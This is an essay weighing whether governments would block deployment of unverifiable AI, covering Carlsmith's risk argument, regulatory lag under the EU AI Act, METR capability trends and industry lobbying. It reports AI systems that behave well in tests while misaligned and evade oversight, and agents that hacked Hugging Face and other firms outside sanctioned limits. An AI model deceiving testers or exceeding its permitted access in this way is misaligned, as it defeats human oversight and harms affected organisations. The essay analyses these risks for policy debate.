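# Whether governments would stop the deployment of unverifiable AI systems

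## What it would mean for a government to stop an AI system

Governments certify aircraft, approve medicines and order faulty cars off the road. It is much less clear whether they would do anything similar for an advanced AI system that nobody can show to be safe, and one of the main arguments that AI could end in catastrophe depends on the answer.

The argument has three steps: developers will build misaligned AI systems, which pursue aims their developers and users did not intend; some of these systems will go into use; and people will then be unable to regain control. The second step is the *deployment premise*, the claim that dangerously misaligned systems will go into use despite known risks. If a government reliably kept such systems out of use, the argument would fail at this step, even if nobody had yet solved the technical problem of building safe ones.

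### Where deployment sits in the argument

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021) divides the argument into six premises about the years up to 2070 and assigns each a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true. The premises concern APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems. These systems outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power in today's world, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and they represent with reasonable accuracy what gaining power over people would involve.

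| Premise | Probability, given the earlier premises | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power in this way, with damage of, say, more than $1 trillion in total | 65% | 14% |
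| 5. The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

An existential catastrophe is, loosely, an event that drastically lowers the value of the futures still open to humanity. Carlsmith rounded the product of the premises' probabilities to 5%, and in May 2022 he added a note raising the estimate to more than 10%. Low and high guesses for the premises gave results from about 1% to about 40%, so the estimate is not precise.

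Premises 2 to 4 cover deployment. They require that someone wants such systems, that the unsafe ones look good enough to release, and that some of those in use do serious harm. Carlsmith's figures imply about a 21% chance that all three hold if premise 1 does (0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65). Because the whole estimate is the product of the premises' probabilities, a policy that halved any one of them would halve the final number.

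Carlsmith points out that if engineers could not build planes that reliably stay in the air, we would expect people to stay on the ground rather than a steady run of crashes. Developers also lose money when their products fail. The 737 MAX crashes cost Boeing about $20 billion directly and tens of billions more in cancelled orders. Carlsmith therefore does not expect anyone to deliberately release a system that plainly misbehaves. The worry is about systems that perform well, which Carlsmith compares to a breed of chimpanzees cleverer than people, confined to a laboratory and willing to design vaccines in return for food. In a pandemic the pressure to use them would be very strong, and anyone who refused would lose ground to rivals who did not. This makes the government's task harder than the aircraft comparison suggests, because officials would have to hold back a product that has passed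 its tests and that many people want.

Carlsmith treats regulation as a partial restraint at several points. Legal and regulatory penalties are among the costs that a developer weighs before release. Drug companies gain from being first to market, yet they have not competed by steadily cutting safety, possibly because regulation, liability and market forces have raised the minimum standard. Carbon emissions are the counterexample. Serious incidents might lead to recalls, new laws, or even global bans on some kinds of automated system, and Carlsmith cites the retreat from nuclear power in countries like the United States as a precedent. The 35% chance that premise 4 is false rests partly on such responses. Government action is therefore a limited reply to the argument, because the 5% estimate already accounts for some of it and only action beyond what Carlsmith expected can lower the figure.

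Carlsmith did not expect much from warnings. Developers may respond to an early failure by training away the visible behaviour and leaving its cause in place. More capable systems can better predict which misbehaviour people will catch, so warnings may become rarer even if the danger does not shrink. Some actors will continue despite warnings, as they have with climate change. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, and governments were discussing it at the highest levels by the late 1960s.

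Carlsmith returned to the role of the state in March 2026, in the essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*. Carlsmith now works at the AI developer Anthropic but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. He is "comparatively optimistic about domestic regulation" and "still fairly pessimistic in a more absolute sense". The essay treats enforceable rules as fairly likely once AI is visibly transforming the world, but leaves open whether they would work. The first obstacle is a lack of political will. Carlsmith would like the law to forbid a developer from proceeding until a neutral third party has certified its safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The outlook is worse for international regulation, because rival countries would not trust any common body with their technical secrets. Carlsmith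 thinks a few years of international restraint is much more feasible than decades.

### Unverifiable systems and dangerous ones

The deployment premise is about systems that are in fact misaligned, but officials will often have no way of knowing which systems those are. They can know that a system is *unverifiable*, meaning that no available test or analysis can show that it will behave safely in use. Such a system may still be safe. A system that is known to be dangerous is a different and easier case, because officials can point to evidence, such as a record of the model deceiving its users or breaking out of a test environment.

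Carlsmith gives two reasons why good behaviour in testing does not settle whether a system is aligned. Testers cannot try everything that a system will meet after release, especially when the world is changing fast and nobody understands how the system works inside. And a misaligned system with long-term aims has a reason to behave well until it is in use. Passing a test may then be only weak evidence that a system is aligned. Suppose, for illustration, that one system in five is misaligned, that aligned systems pass a safety test 95% of the time, and that misaligned ones pass it 80% of the time because they can tell a test from real use. A system that passes still has a 17% chance of being misaligned (0.16 out of 0.92), compared with 20% before the test.

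So a government that wanted to keep misaligned systems out of use would have to stop all unverifiable systems, including harmless ones. Whether it could do so depends on who carries the burden of proof. An unverifiable system can go on the market if officials must prove that it is dangerous, but not if the developer must prove that it is safe.

The stricter rule would also delay the benefits of safe AI, which might save lives and reduce other threats to civilisation. Carlsmith estimates that another year of delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk from misaligned AI by at least some amount between 0.1 and 1 percentage points. The lower figure corresponds to the yearly risk of some other existential catastrophe, and the higher one roughly to an average person's yearly risk of death. Carlsmith thinks the first years of a pause would easily reduce the risk by enough, but warns against demanding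 something like a formal proof of safety before lifting the pause.

### Delay, condition, block, recall

Deployment means making a model available for use outside the team that built it, whether to selected customers or to the public. Carlsmith instead defines it as the point where a system leaves the testing environment and gains influence in the real world, and adds that this often happens gradually. A model may have real influence without being released if its builders rely on it for important work. The same is true of a model that escapes from its test environment, which Carlsmith calls unintentional deployment. A government would have no launch to forbid in either case.

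A *stop* is a government act that delays, conditions, blocks or recalls a deployment. A delay postpones release until a set date or until certain work is complete. It helps only if someone learns something in the meantime, which may not happen with an unverifiable system. Over 1,000 employees of frontier AI developers (those building the most capable general-purpose models) have signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for a related kind of delay, which they call pacing. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* uses the term to mean moderating when developers in a given jurisdiction produce systems above some level of capability. Pacing would therefore apply to development, well before release.

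A government can put conditions on a release, such as limits on who may use the model or for what, or it can block the release entirely. Conditions can reduce the risk that a misaligned system seeks power, because whether it does so depends partly on the situations it encounters, and a government can keep it out of some of them.

A recall withdraws a model already in use, as happened to Anthropic's models on the US government's orders in June 2026. By then, officials may have evidence that testing did not produce, but customers have also built their work around the model. If the model is open-weight, meaning the developer has published its numerical parameters, copies will keep running wherever people have saved them.

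An official can do any of these things without making the deployment premise false. Delaying a misaligned system by a month achieves very little if the system is then released unchanged.

### Knowledge, power, will and reach

For a stop to succeed, four conditions have to hold:

- *Knowledge*: officials recognise the problem.
- *Power*: the law lets them act.
- *Will*: they choose to act.
- *Reach*: the order takes effect in time and covers the system wherever it runs.

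In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) similarly separate the ability to halt dangerous AI work from the political will to do so. They write for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that regards human extinction as a likely result of the present course. They want governments to build an Off Switch, the technical, legal and institutional means of halting such work on demand. They think the will to use it can come later, and that even people who see no need for a halt today should want humanity to be capable of one.

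As a purely illustrative example, a government might have a probability of 0.6 for knowledge, 0.7 for power, 0.5 for will and 0.5 for reach. If the four conditions are independent, multiplying them gives about a 10% chance of a stop, even though each condition is at least 50% likely. A much better government, with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.8, would still have only about a 52% chance.

A government may also have to succeed more than once. Carlsmith expects the number of actors able to build APS systems to grow over time unless people actively try to prevent it. If the better government had to stop five dangerous systems separately, with an independent 52% chance each time, its chance of stopping all five would be 0.52⁵, or under 4%. With one lasting rule that covered all five, the government would have to succeed only once, so its chance of stopping them all would return to 52%.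 But a lasting rule could also fail for all five at once if legislators wrote it badly or repealed it.

These calculations treat the conditions as independent, but they are not. Officials who see a danger clearly are more likely to want to act on it, and politicians who are determined enough to act can change the law. One frightening incident might make all four conditions more likely. Suppose such an incident has a 50% chance of happening. If it happens, the conditions have probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.8; if it does not, they have probabilities of 0.3, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.2. The averages are 0.6, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.5, the same as the weaker government's figures. But the chance of a stop is now about 26% instead of 10%, because the conditions tend to hold or fail together. If they were linked as tightly as possible, with the same averages, the chance could reach 50%.

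These links can also make a government less likely to stop a system. Test results that alarm a safety official may convince a defence ministry that it needs the system. Poor reach can also weaken will, because, as Carlsmith observes, people who can foresee that a scheme of restraint will fail are less likely to set it up. They might well foresee failure. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of AI performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a rogue project with a tenth of the leader's computing power would catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years.

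Multiplying the probabilities of the four conditions may also make a stop look too unlikely. Carlsmith warns that people who estimate a chain of premises may forget to take the earlier ones as given when they judge the later ones, and may avoid very high probabilities, so that each added premise lowers the product too far. In Carlsmith's own argument, these habits would lead people to underestimate the chance of catastrophe, whereas here they would lead people to overestimate the chance that the system is deployed. Even if no government stops the system, the developer might still hold it back.

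People tend to hold one of four views on what governments would do, and each depends mainly on a different condition. Some doubt governments' reach, because they think regulation moves too slowly and an order would come when the system is already in wide use. Others doubt governments' power, because they expect industry to shape the rules in its own favour until officials lack the authority to refuse a release. A third group doubts governments' will to stop the most capable AI, because it believes they want it in use for growth or military strength. The fourth group disagrees with the others and thinks governments act, sometimes drastically, once a danger is visible, so the main condition is knowledge of the danger.

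## The case that regulation moves too slowly

A legislature needs years to pass a major law, while AI developers release better models every few months. Someone who doubts that governments would stop an unverifiable system can cite this mismatch without assuming that officials are timid or beholden to industry. *Regulatory lag* is the delay between a change in technology and the rule that addresses it. If the lag is longer than the time a dangerous system takes to go from the laboratory to wide use, even a well-drafted rule comes too late for that system.

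### Too early to know, too late to change

The worry is older than modern AI. Collingridge (1980) pointed out in *The social control of technology* that people can avoid a technology's bad effects only if they recognize or foresee them while the technology can still be changed. Early on, changing it is easy, but people cannot predict what it will do to society. Once the effects are clear, firms and customers have built so much around the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge called this the dilemma of control.

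In *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, Liebert and Schmidt (2010) identified three assumptions behind the dilemma, about time, knowledge and power, and questioned whether they still hold for newer technologies. The assumption about knowledge may be too optimistic for advanced AI, because most products reveal their faults in use, but a misaligned system might not do so for a long time. The assumption about power may be too pessimistic, at least for a model that runs only on its developer's own servers. The developer can switch such a model off in a day, with some disruption to customers, whereas nobody can remove a motorway network that quickly. This does not apply to open-weight models, which nobody can fully recall.

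Collingridge argued against relying on better forecasts and looked for ways to keep a technology controllable after its effects had appeared.

Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, calls a related difficulty the *pacing problem*. In ASU News' *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends* (2018), he defined it as a situation "where the speed of technology outpaces the speed of governance and regulation". (This is unrelated to the "pacing" that AI developers' employees have asked for.)

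Regulation moves slowly partly because statutes tend to lock in the facts as legislators understood them at the time. In 1990 the US Congress tied a schedule of clean-air duties to the ozone limit then in force, although the law required the Environmental Protection Agency to review that limit every five years. When the agency changed the limit in 1997, the schedule no longer made sense, and long litigation followed.

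The institutions have also slowed down. Legislatures take up only a few issues each session, often after a disaster, and may not return to a subject for decades. US agencies must produce more and more analysis for their rules to survive court challenges. The courts are no faster. In 2001, the judges in the Microsoft antitrust case were assessing conduct that was six years old, in an industry that had since changed.

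### The EU AI Act, step by step

The EU AI Act provides a way to measure the lag because it is a broad AI law with a published date for every step.

| Step | Date | Months after proposal |
|---|---|---|
| The European Commission proposes the Act | 21 April 2021 | 0 |
| The Act enters into force | 1 August 2024 | 39 |
| Duties begin for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | 51 |
| The Commission can enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | 63 |
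| Main duties begin for high-risk uses listed in the Act | 2 December 2027 (first planned for 2 August 2026) | 79 |
| Main duties begin for high-risk AI inside regulated products | 2 August 2028 | 87 |

The 2021 proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks and include all the frontier models. Legislators noticed the gap and added a chapter during the negotiations, before the vote. Someone who believes regulation lags can still point out that the draft was out of date before it became law.

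The EU deliberately left a year between the start of developers' duties and the start of enforcement. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, developers of the most advanced models already had to assess and reduce serious risks during that year, while the Commission's AI Office held "technical compliance dialogues" with them. The office could not yet fine anyone or have a model withdrawn.

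In July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models, acting on their own outside a test environment, had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) notes that the EU's powers to enforce the Act were then still days away, as was its 36-person evaluation unit.

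The AI Office's powers took more than five years to create, but the office began using them within weeks. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after they took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By mid-October, Euronews was reporting that the office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their agents had hacked other firms. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a dispute among lawyers over whether the Act extended that far.

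The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed on 19 November 2025 to postpone the rules for high-risk systems, such as AI used as a safety component in a product. The resulting law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline. Its preamble attributes the delay to the late arrival of technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities. Gao reported that by March 2026, seven months after the deadline for naming a contact point, only eight member states had told the Commission who theirs would be. Much of the delay therefore came after the original law was passed. The postponement left the powers over frontier models largely unchanged. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* noted, while the proposal was still under negotiation, that it did not directly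 affect them.

The amendment took about eight months from proposal to entry into force, compared with 39 months for the Act itself. EU institutions can evidently legislate quickly when a deadline is close. But the amendment mostly postponed the Act, and it may be easier to agree on a delay than on restrictions.

### What happens to AI in two years

Whether five years, or even eight months, is a long time in AI depends on how fast the models improve. The most widely used measure of that pace comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Ziegler, Barnes, Chan and co-authors (2025) timed skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks and then gave the same tasks to AI models. A model's 50% *time horizon* is how long skilled people take on the tasks that the model completes half the time. In March 2025 the best models had a horizon of around 50 minutes, and the figure had doubled about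 every seven months since 2019.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the doubling time had fallen to about 3.6 months by November 2026. The best public models reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks.

A quantity that doubles every *d* months grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*) over *t* months. At the current doubling time of 3.6 months, a 24-month legislative process, which is quick for a major law, spans 24/3.6 ≈ 6.7 doublings, or roughly hundredfold growth. If the trend held, a horizon of 27 hours would become 2,700 hours, well over a year of full-time work, between the first draft of a law and its final vote. At the old seven-month pace, the increase over the same two years would have been elevenfold. During the AI Act's one-year gap between duties and enforcement, the increase would be tenfold at the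 current rate.

New models also arrive far more often than new laws. Cotra (2026) noted in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 two and a half months after Opus 4.5. At that rate, a single developer would release nine more models during a two-year legislative process.

The gap between AI development and regulation could widen further. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a METR study of Anthropic. The study estimated that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. According to METR, AI doing AI research probably accounted for more than half of the acceleration. Parliaments can use AI to draft bills, but drafting rarely delays them.

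A model with a 27-hour horizon fails half the time on tasks of that length, so nobody can rely on it for them. The figure also does not mean that the model works unattended for 27 hours, and it is weak evidence about work whose results a computer cannot check. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

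A hundredfold longer horizon does not mean a hundredfold gain in ability either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time, so the similar difficulty of shorter tasks does not explain the recent growth in horizons.

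The estimated doubling time is more robust than the estimated horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reran the analysis with the uncertainty about human completion times included. A systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A 10% error in the doubling time would put the two-year increase between 67-fold and 170-fold, which hardly changes the argument.

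Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes a more serious objection. Using data on how OpenAI's and Google's own staff use AI, Naam found that estimates based on METR's trend were 33 times longer than the task lengths AI handled at OpenAI with 80% success, and 41 times longer than those at Google. This gap adds little time if growth is exponential, since a factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 18 months at METR's rate. But Naam also argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal figure rose much more slowly than the trend between June and October. If that continues, legislators have much longer than the chart suggests.

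Even a perfect measure of capability would not show how dangerous a system is, because a model with a long horizon may be well aligned. The pace of progress matters mainly because a law that names a level of capability, or prescribes a particular test, depends on a forecast that a parliament would have to defend for years, and forecasts in this field are poor. In January 2026 Cotra's median guess for the longest horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours. Seven weeks later Cotra, who had since joined METR, thought the software forecasts were much too conservative, because Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66. Yet METR's November figure of up to 27 hours, though measured on different tasks, is close to the original guess.

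### Rules that do not need to keep up

Legislatures are slow, but governments can act without new laws. A president or minister who already has the legal authority can sign an order within hours, and the US government had Anthropic's models taken offline in June 2026 without a new act of Congress. If such an order took two weeks to prepare, the time horizon would grow by about 10% in that period, which is trivial compared with a hundredfold increase.

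Legislators can also settle the principle and leave the details to an agency. The EU's 2026 amendment lets the Commission revise some technical lists and requirements without a new law. But delegation can be slow too. The same amendment gives the Commission until August 2027 to decide which duties to relax for products that other safety laws already cover, and missing standards, which legislators had also left to others to write, delayed the high-risk rules. Another option is regular review. California's 1990 mandate for zero-emission cars came with a review every two years, which let regulators adjust to what carmakers could build but also led them to postpone the requirements repeatedly.

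The more basic weakness of the lag argument is that it assumes a product is legal until a rule forbids it. If the law puts the burden of proof on the developer, the restriction already applies, and slow officials delay the release. Such a rule need not mention time horizons, and it would apply equally to models with horizons of 27 hours and 2,700 hours.

An American food law shows how lag can leave a rule too strict. In 1958 the Delaney Clause banned any food additive found to cause cancer in people or animals. Scientists soon discovered that at least half of all chemicals could cause some form of cancer in animals at very high doses. Regulators tried to exempt additives with trivial risks, but the courts refused to let them, and Congress did not update the clause until 1996, so the law stayed badly out of date and too strict for decades. Whether obsolete AI regulation would be too strict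 or too weak also depends on what the old rule does by default, though people who fear obsolescence usually imagine the rule as too weak.

A rule on the burden of proof still leaves some of the lag. The rule can stay the same for decades, but the tests developers use to meet it must change. METR had to add harder tasks because the best models had nearly exhausted the old ones. If testing falls behind, officials must either refuse everything or accept evidence they know to be weak, and refusing everything becomes harder to sustain as the benefits of the products awaiting approval grow.

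Approval at release may also come too late. *Why we should regulate AI before development*, an article from the think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), argues that a dangerous model exists inside the laboratory before anyone checks it, and that someone may steal or leak it, as happened with Meta's LLaMA. People can also alter a model after it is approved. Researchers have removed a model's safeguards with further training for as little as $200, so an approval may not hold for the version people run. CFG wants states to decide which systems are too risky to develop at all, and such a rule has to be in place even sooner than a rule on release.

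The lag argument still holds almost entirely for the time it takes to pass a rule. Suppose AI becomes dangerous at a particular time horizon. At the current rate of progress, a legislature that needs 24 months would have to begin when models had reached about a hundredth of that horizon, long before there was much evidence of danger. A legislature that could finish in eight months, as the EU did with its postponement, could wait until models had reached about a fifth of it.

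## The case that industry influence weakens regulation

Legislators who start early enough can still pass a weak law if the industry shapes it in its own favour, which is known as *regulatory capture*. Officials might then have to take a developer's word that a system is safe.

### Why a few firms can outweigh millions of people

In the 1960s the economist Mancur Olson explained why small groups whose members each have a lot at stake organise better than large groups whose members each have little. Suppose a safety rule would cost five AI developers $1 billion each and would be worth $30 to each of 300 million people. The public would gain $9 billion and the firms would lose $5 billion, so the rule is worth having. But each firm could spend hundreds of millions of dollars fighting the rule and still come out ahead if the rule failed. No member of the public has a reason to spend more than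 $30 defending it, and most will spend nothing, because they get the benefit whether or not they help.

The economist George Stigler developed the theory of regulatory capture in 1971. The R Street Institute, a think tank, summarises it as small organised groups lobbying for favourable laws, especially among the legislators whose committees oversee their industry. In Stigler's model, established firms want more regulation because licences and entry rules keep competitors out. Later researchers added firms that want weak rules or none. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) counts both as capture, provided that industry influence caused the outcome and the outcome harms the public interest.

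Industry influence could leave dangerous systems in use whether it leads to weak rules or to barriers to entry. Weak rules let everyone deploy. Entry barriers would mainly stop newcomers' systems, and the most capable models usually come from established firms.

Capture is hard to prove because one must show that industry caused the outcome. Nobody can observe what politicians would have done without lobbying, and if they would have rejected a rule anyway, the lack of that rule is not capture.

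### What the money bought in the 2026 midterms

Campaign spending is the easiest form of influence to measure. Super PACs are committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026), which used data from a tracker run by the writer Molly White.

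The money came from two opposing camps. Leading the Future, the largest network, wants light regulation and a single national standard. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna gave another $25 million. The network and its affiliates raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, according to NOTUS (2026). The rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Sledge (2026) reported in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave it $1 million. Anthropic itself gave millions to an associated nonprofit, on the condition that none of it be spent on elections.

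The table shows some of the races they targeted, using figures from Sataua and from White's *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (2026).

| Race | Spending by groups for lighter regulation | Spending by groups for stronger safeguards | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | $8.1 million against Alex Bores | About $15 million for Bores | Bores lost |
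| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8 million for Darline Graham (R) | | Graham lost |
| Montana 1st District | $590,000 for Aaron Flint (R) | | Flint lost |
| North Carolina 1st District | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R), in the primary | $612,000 against Buckhout | Buckhout lost |
| Florida 25th District | $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz (D) | $857,000 for Scott Singer (R) | Moskowitz won |
| Colorado 8th District | | $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R) | Evans lost |
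| Nebraska, Senate | | $274,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) | Ricketts won |
| Alabama 2nd District | | $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R), in the primary | Marques lost the general election |

Neither camp did well. The groups for lighter regulation got the result they wanted in two of their five races here, and the other side did in three of its six. Even the defeat of Bores, who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act on AI safety, was a doubtful success for Leading the Future, because the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. Bores told Sledge that the spending had drawn more attention to the issue.

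Leading the Future's overall record looks better. An article on Ted Lieu's congressional website reported in mid-2026 that 25 of the 28 candidates the group backed had won their primaries. But a committee can raise its win rate by backing candidates who would have won anyway. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) showed this for Fairshake, the cryptocurrency committee on which the AI committees were modelled. Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. After New York, the AI networks largely avoided close contests. Sledge found in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

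Money for a safe candidate can still buy goodwill. According to the tracker in White's newsletter, Citation Needed, donors linked to AI companies gave $108,887 to Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, and $104,300 to Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader, both of whom held safe seats. Fear of a committee can also influence legislators it never advertises against, although White thinks November's losses have weakened that threat, at least for Fairshake.

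Olson's argument is strongest on issues that most voters ignore, and voters no longer ignore AI. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reported that voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures on election night. In a May poll of Republican voters by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation, 87% wanted the government to have the power to block models that threaten national security. But voters who are angry about data centres may not support a testing regime, and people can support a policy in a poll without giving anything up for it.

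Firms that want no binding federal rule also have an easier task than their opponents, because they succeed whenever Congress fails to agree. Poor election results are therefore weak evidence that the industry has lost influence over legislation. However, Leading the Future's other aim, a national standard that overrides state laws, does require Congress to act.

### Expertise, hiring and access

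Firms may have the most influence outside elections. Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts from academia, government and civil society about how firms shape US policy. Agenda-setting, in which firms influence which problems and solutions policymakers consider, came up in 15 interviews, more than direct advocacy (13), influence over academic research (10) or the selective release of information (9). The experts worried mainly that regulatory capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or rules that overemphasized some goals at the expense of others.

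The interviews record what 17 people outside industry believed in 2024, so they cannot show how much industry influence changed any law. Lobbying figures cannot show this either. The number of lobbyists working on AI in Washington rose by 120% in 2023, and industry organisations hired 85% of them, but heavy lobbying can still fail. Wei and colleagues note that companies fought the regulation of general-purpose models in the EU AI Act, and legislators included it anyway. Companies also lobbied against SB 1047, a California safety bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024.

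Officials' dependence on firms for information may matter more than lobbying. According to a policy brief from Mila, a Canadian AI research institute, regulators struggle to recruit specialists because private firms pay more. If no one but the developers understands the technology, officials may come to see its risks as the developers do. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) likewise describes policymakers who know they lack expertise and ask the dominant firms for it, although those firms have a stake in the advice they give.

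Regulators' dependence on developers for evidence is a particular problem with unverifiable systems. The developer knows how it trained the model, controls access to it and has the most complete test results. If the law requires officials to prove that a model is dangerous, they need evidence that the developer holds. Requiring the developer to prove safety would give it a reason to disclose more, though it could still choose which tests to present.

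People also move between government and AI companies. Amodei has written that every major AI company, including Anthropic, has hired policy experts from both parties and recent administrations. Fortune reported in November 2026 that OpenAI hired Dan Driscoll, a former Army Secretary, two months after he resigned from the Pentagon. A hire alone is not evidence that anyone changed a policy, but it gives the firm contacts, and an official who hopes for a job in industry may hesitate to offend a future employer. Moves in the other direction can help a government, since someone who has worked at a developer knows what to ask.

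### How the draft order of May 2026 shrank

A US executive order on frontier AI shows more clearly what personal access can achieve. The White House prepared it after Anthropic's Mythos Preview model identified thousands of previously unknown flaws in operating systems and browsers. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* (2026), an early unsigned draft would have made government vetting mandatory. By May the plan was already voluntary, and developers could give security agencies access to their most advanced models up to 90 days before release.

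President Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May, but he postponed the signing while technology executives were already travelling to Washington for the ceremony. "I didn't like certain aspects of it," he told reporters, adding that the order might get in the way of America's lead over China.

Reports of who persuaded Trump rely mainly on unnamed sources. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reports that Trump spoke between Wednesday night and Thursday morning with Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI and David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency until March. People familiar with the matter told Semafor that the three succeeded by appealing to sympathetic officials at the National Economic Council and in the vice president's office.

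*Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) compiled other press accounts. Sacks had left the post but still attended official briefings on the order that week, and had reportedly said he would not oppose it. He then reportedly warned Trump that voluntary vetting would become de facto licensing, with firms waiting for approval that no law required, and that a later administration could easily make the vetting compulsory.

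These reports agree on the main events but do not establish that the calls caused the postponement. One of Axios' sources said the main reason was that Trump "just hates regulation". If so, the order might have stalled without any calls, and that would not be capture under Wei and colleagues' definition. The Commerce Department and the intelligence agencies were also fighting over who would run the testing, and someone in the industry questioned why the draft gave the Treasury a leading role in finding and fixing security flaws.

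The industry was not united either. Anthropic and OpenAI had both indicated they favoured the voluntary scheme. Olson's theory explains why a few firms can organise easily, but it assumes they want the same thing.

Trump signed a revised order in private on 2 June, 12 days after the cancelled ceremony. It cut the maximum review from 90 days to 30, although some in the industry had wanted 14. The lobbying firm BGR (2026) compared the texts and found only one other notable difference, a formal role for the Commerce Secretary. Sean Cooksey, a BGR managing director and former counsel to Vice President Vance, called the order "substantially the same" as earlier drafts and concluded that Sacks had lost overall despite a partial win.

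The lost 60 days matter more than they may seem to. At the current rate of progress estimated by METR, the best models' time horizon grows by about 77% in 90 days and 21% in 30, so a developer that waited the full 90 days would release a much more dated product. Testers lost two-thirds of the maximum time they would have had to find problems. But neither version let the government block a model. The change from mandatory to voluntary vetting may have mattered much more, but there is less evidence about why it happened.

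### When developers ask for binding rules

Eight days after Trump signed, Amodei asked for much more in an essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei 2026). He proposed rules modelled on those of the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. A qualified third party would have to test every model above a threshold of computing power for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated AI research that could accelerate the other three. The government could "block or deter" deployment if the assessment led it to judge the risks unacceptable. Amodei also wanted the government to be able to reverse a release.

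The proposal limits this power to the four risks and calls for protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Anthropic's full framework adds procedural, judicial and structural safeguards against overly broad discretion, and an annual review of which developers the rules cover. Firms that broke the rules would pay penalties based on their worldwide revenue, and the penalties would increase with repeated violations.

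It is unclear how the proposal would treat an unverifiable system. Amodei writes at one point that the government should block models that "do not meet high standards of safety", which would put the burden of proof on the developer. But the more detailed version requires a finding of unacceptable risk, which would leave the burden with the government.

Critics see the proposal as the kind of regulatory capture Stigler first described. *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, compares it to drug companies designing an approval process so expensive that generic manufacturers cannot enter the market. The article is concerned with the effect on open models, which compete with Anthropic's paid services. The economist Bruce Yandle's phrase "bootleggers and Baptists" describes how such a rule can gain support: Baptists back a ban on Sunday alcohol sales out of conviction,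 while bootleggers back it because it increases their sales. Similarly, Amodei may sincerely fear the four risks while running a company that would profit from the rules.

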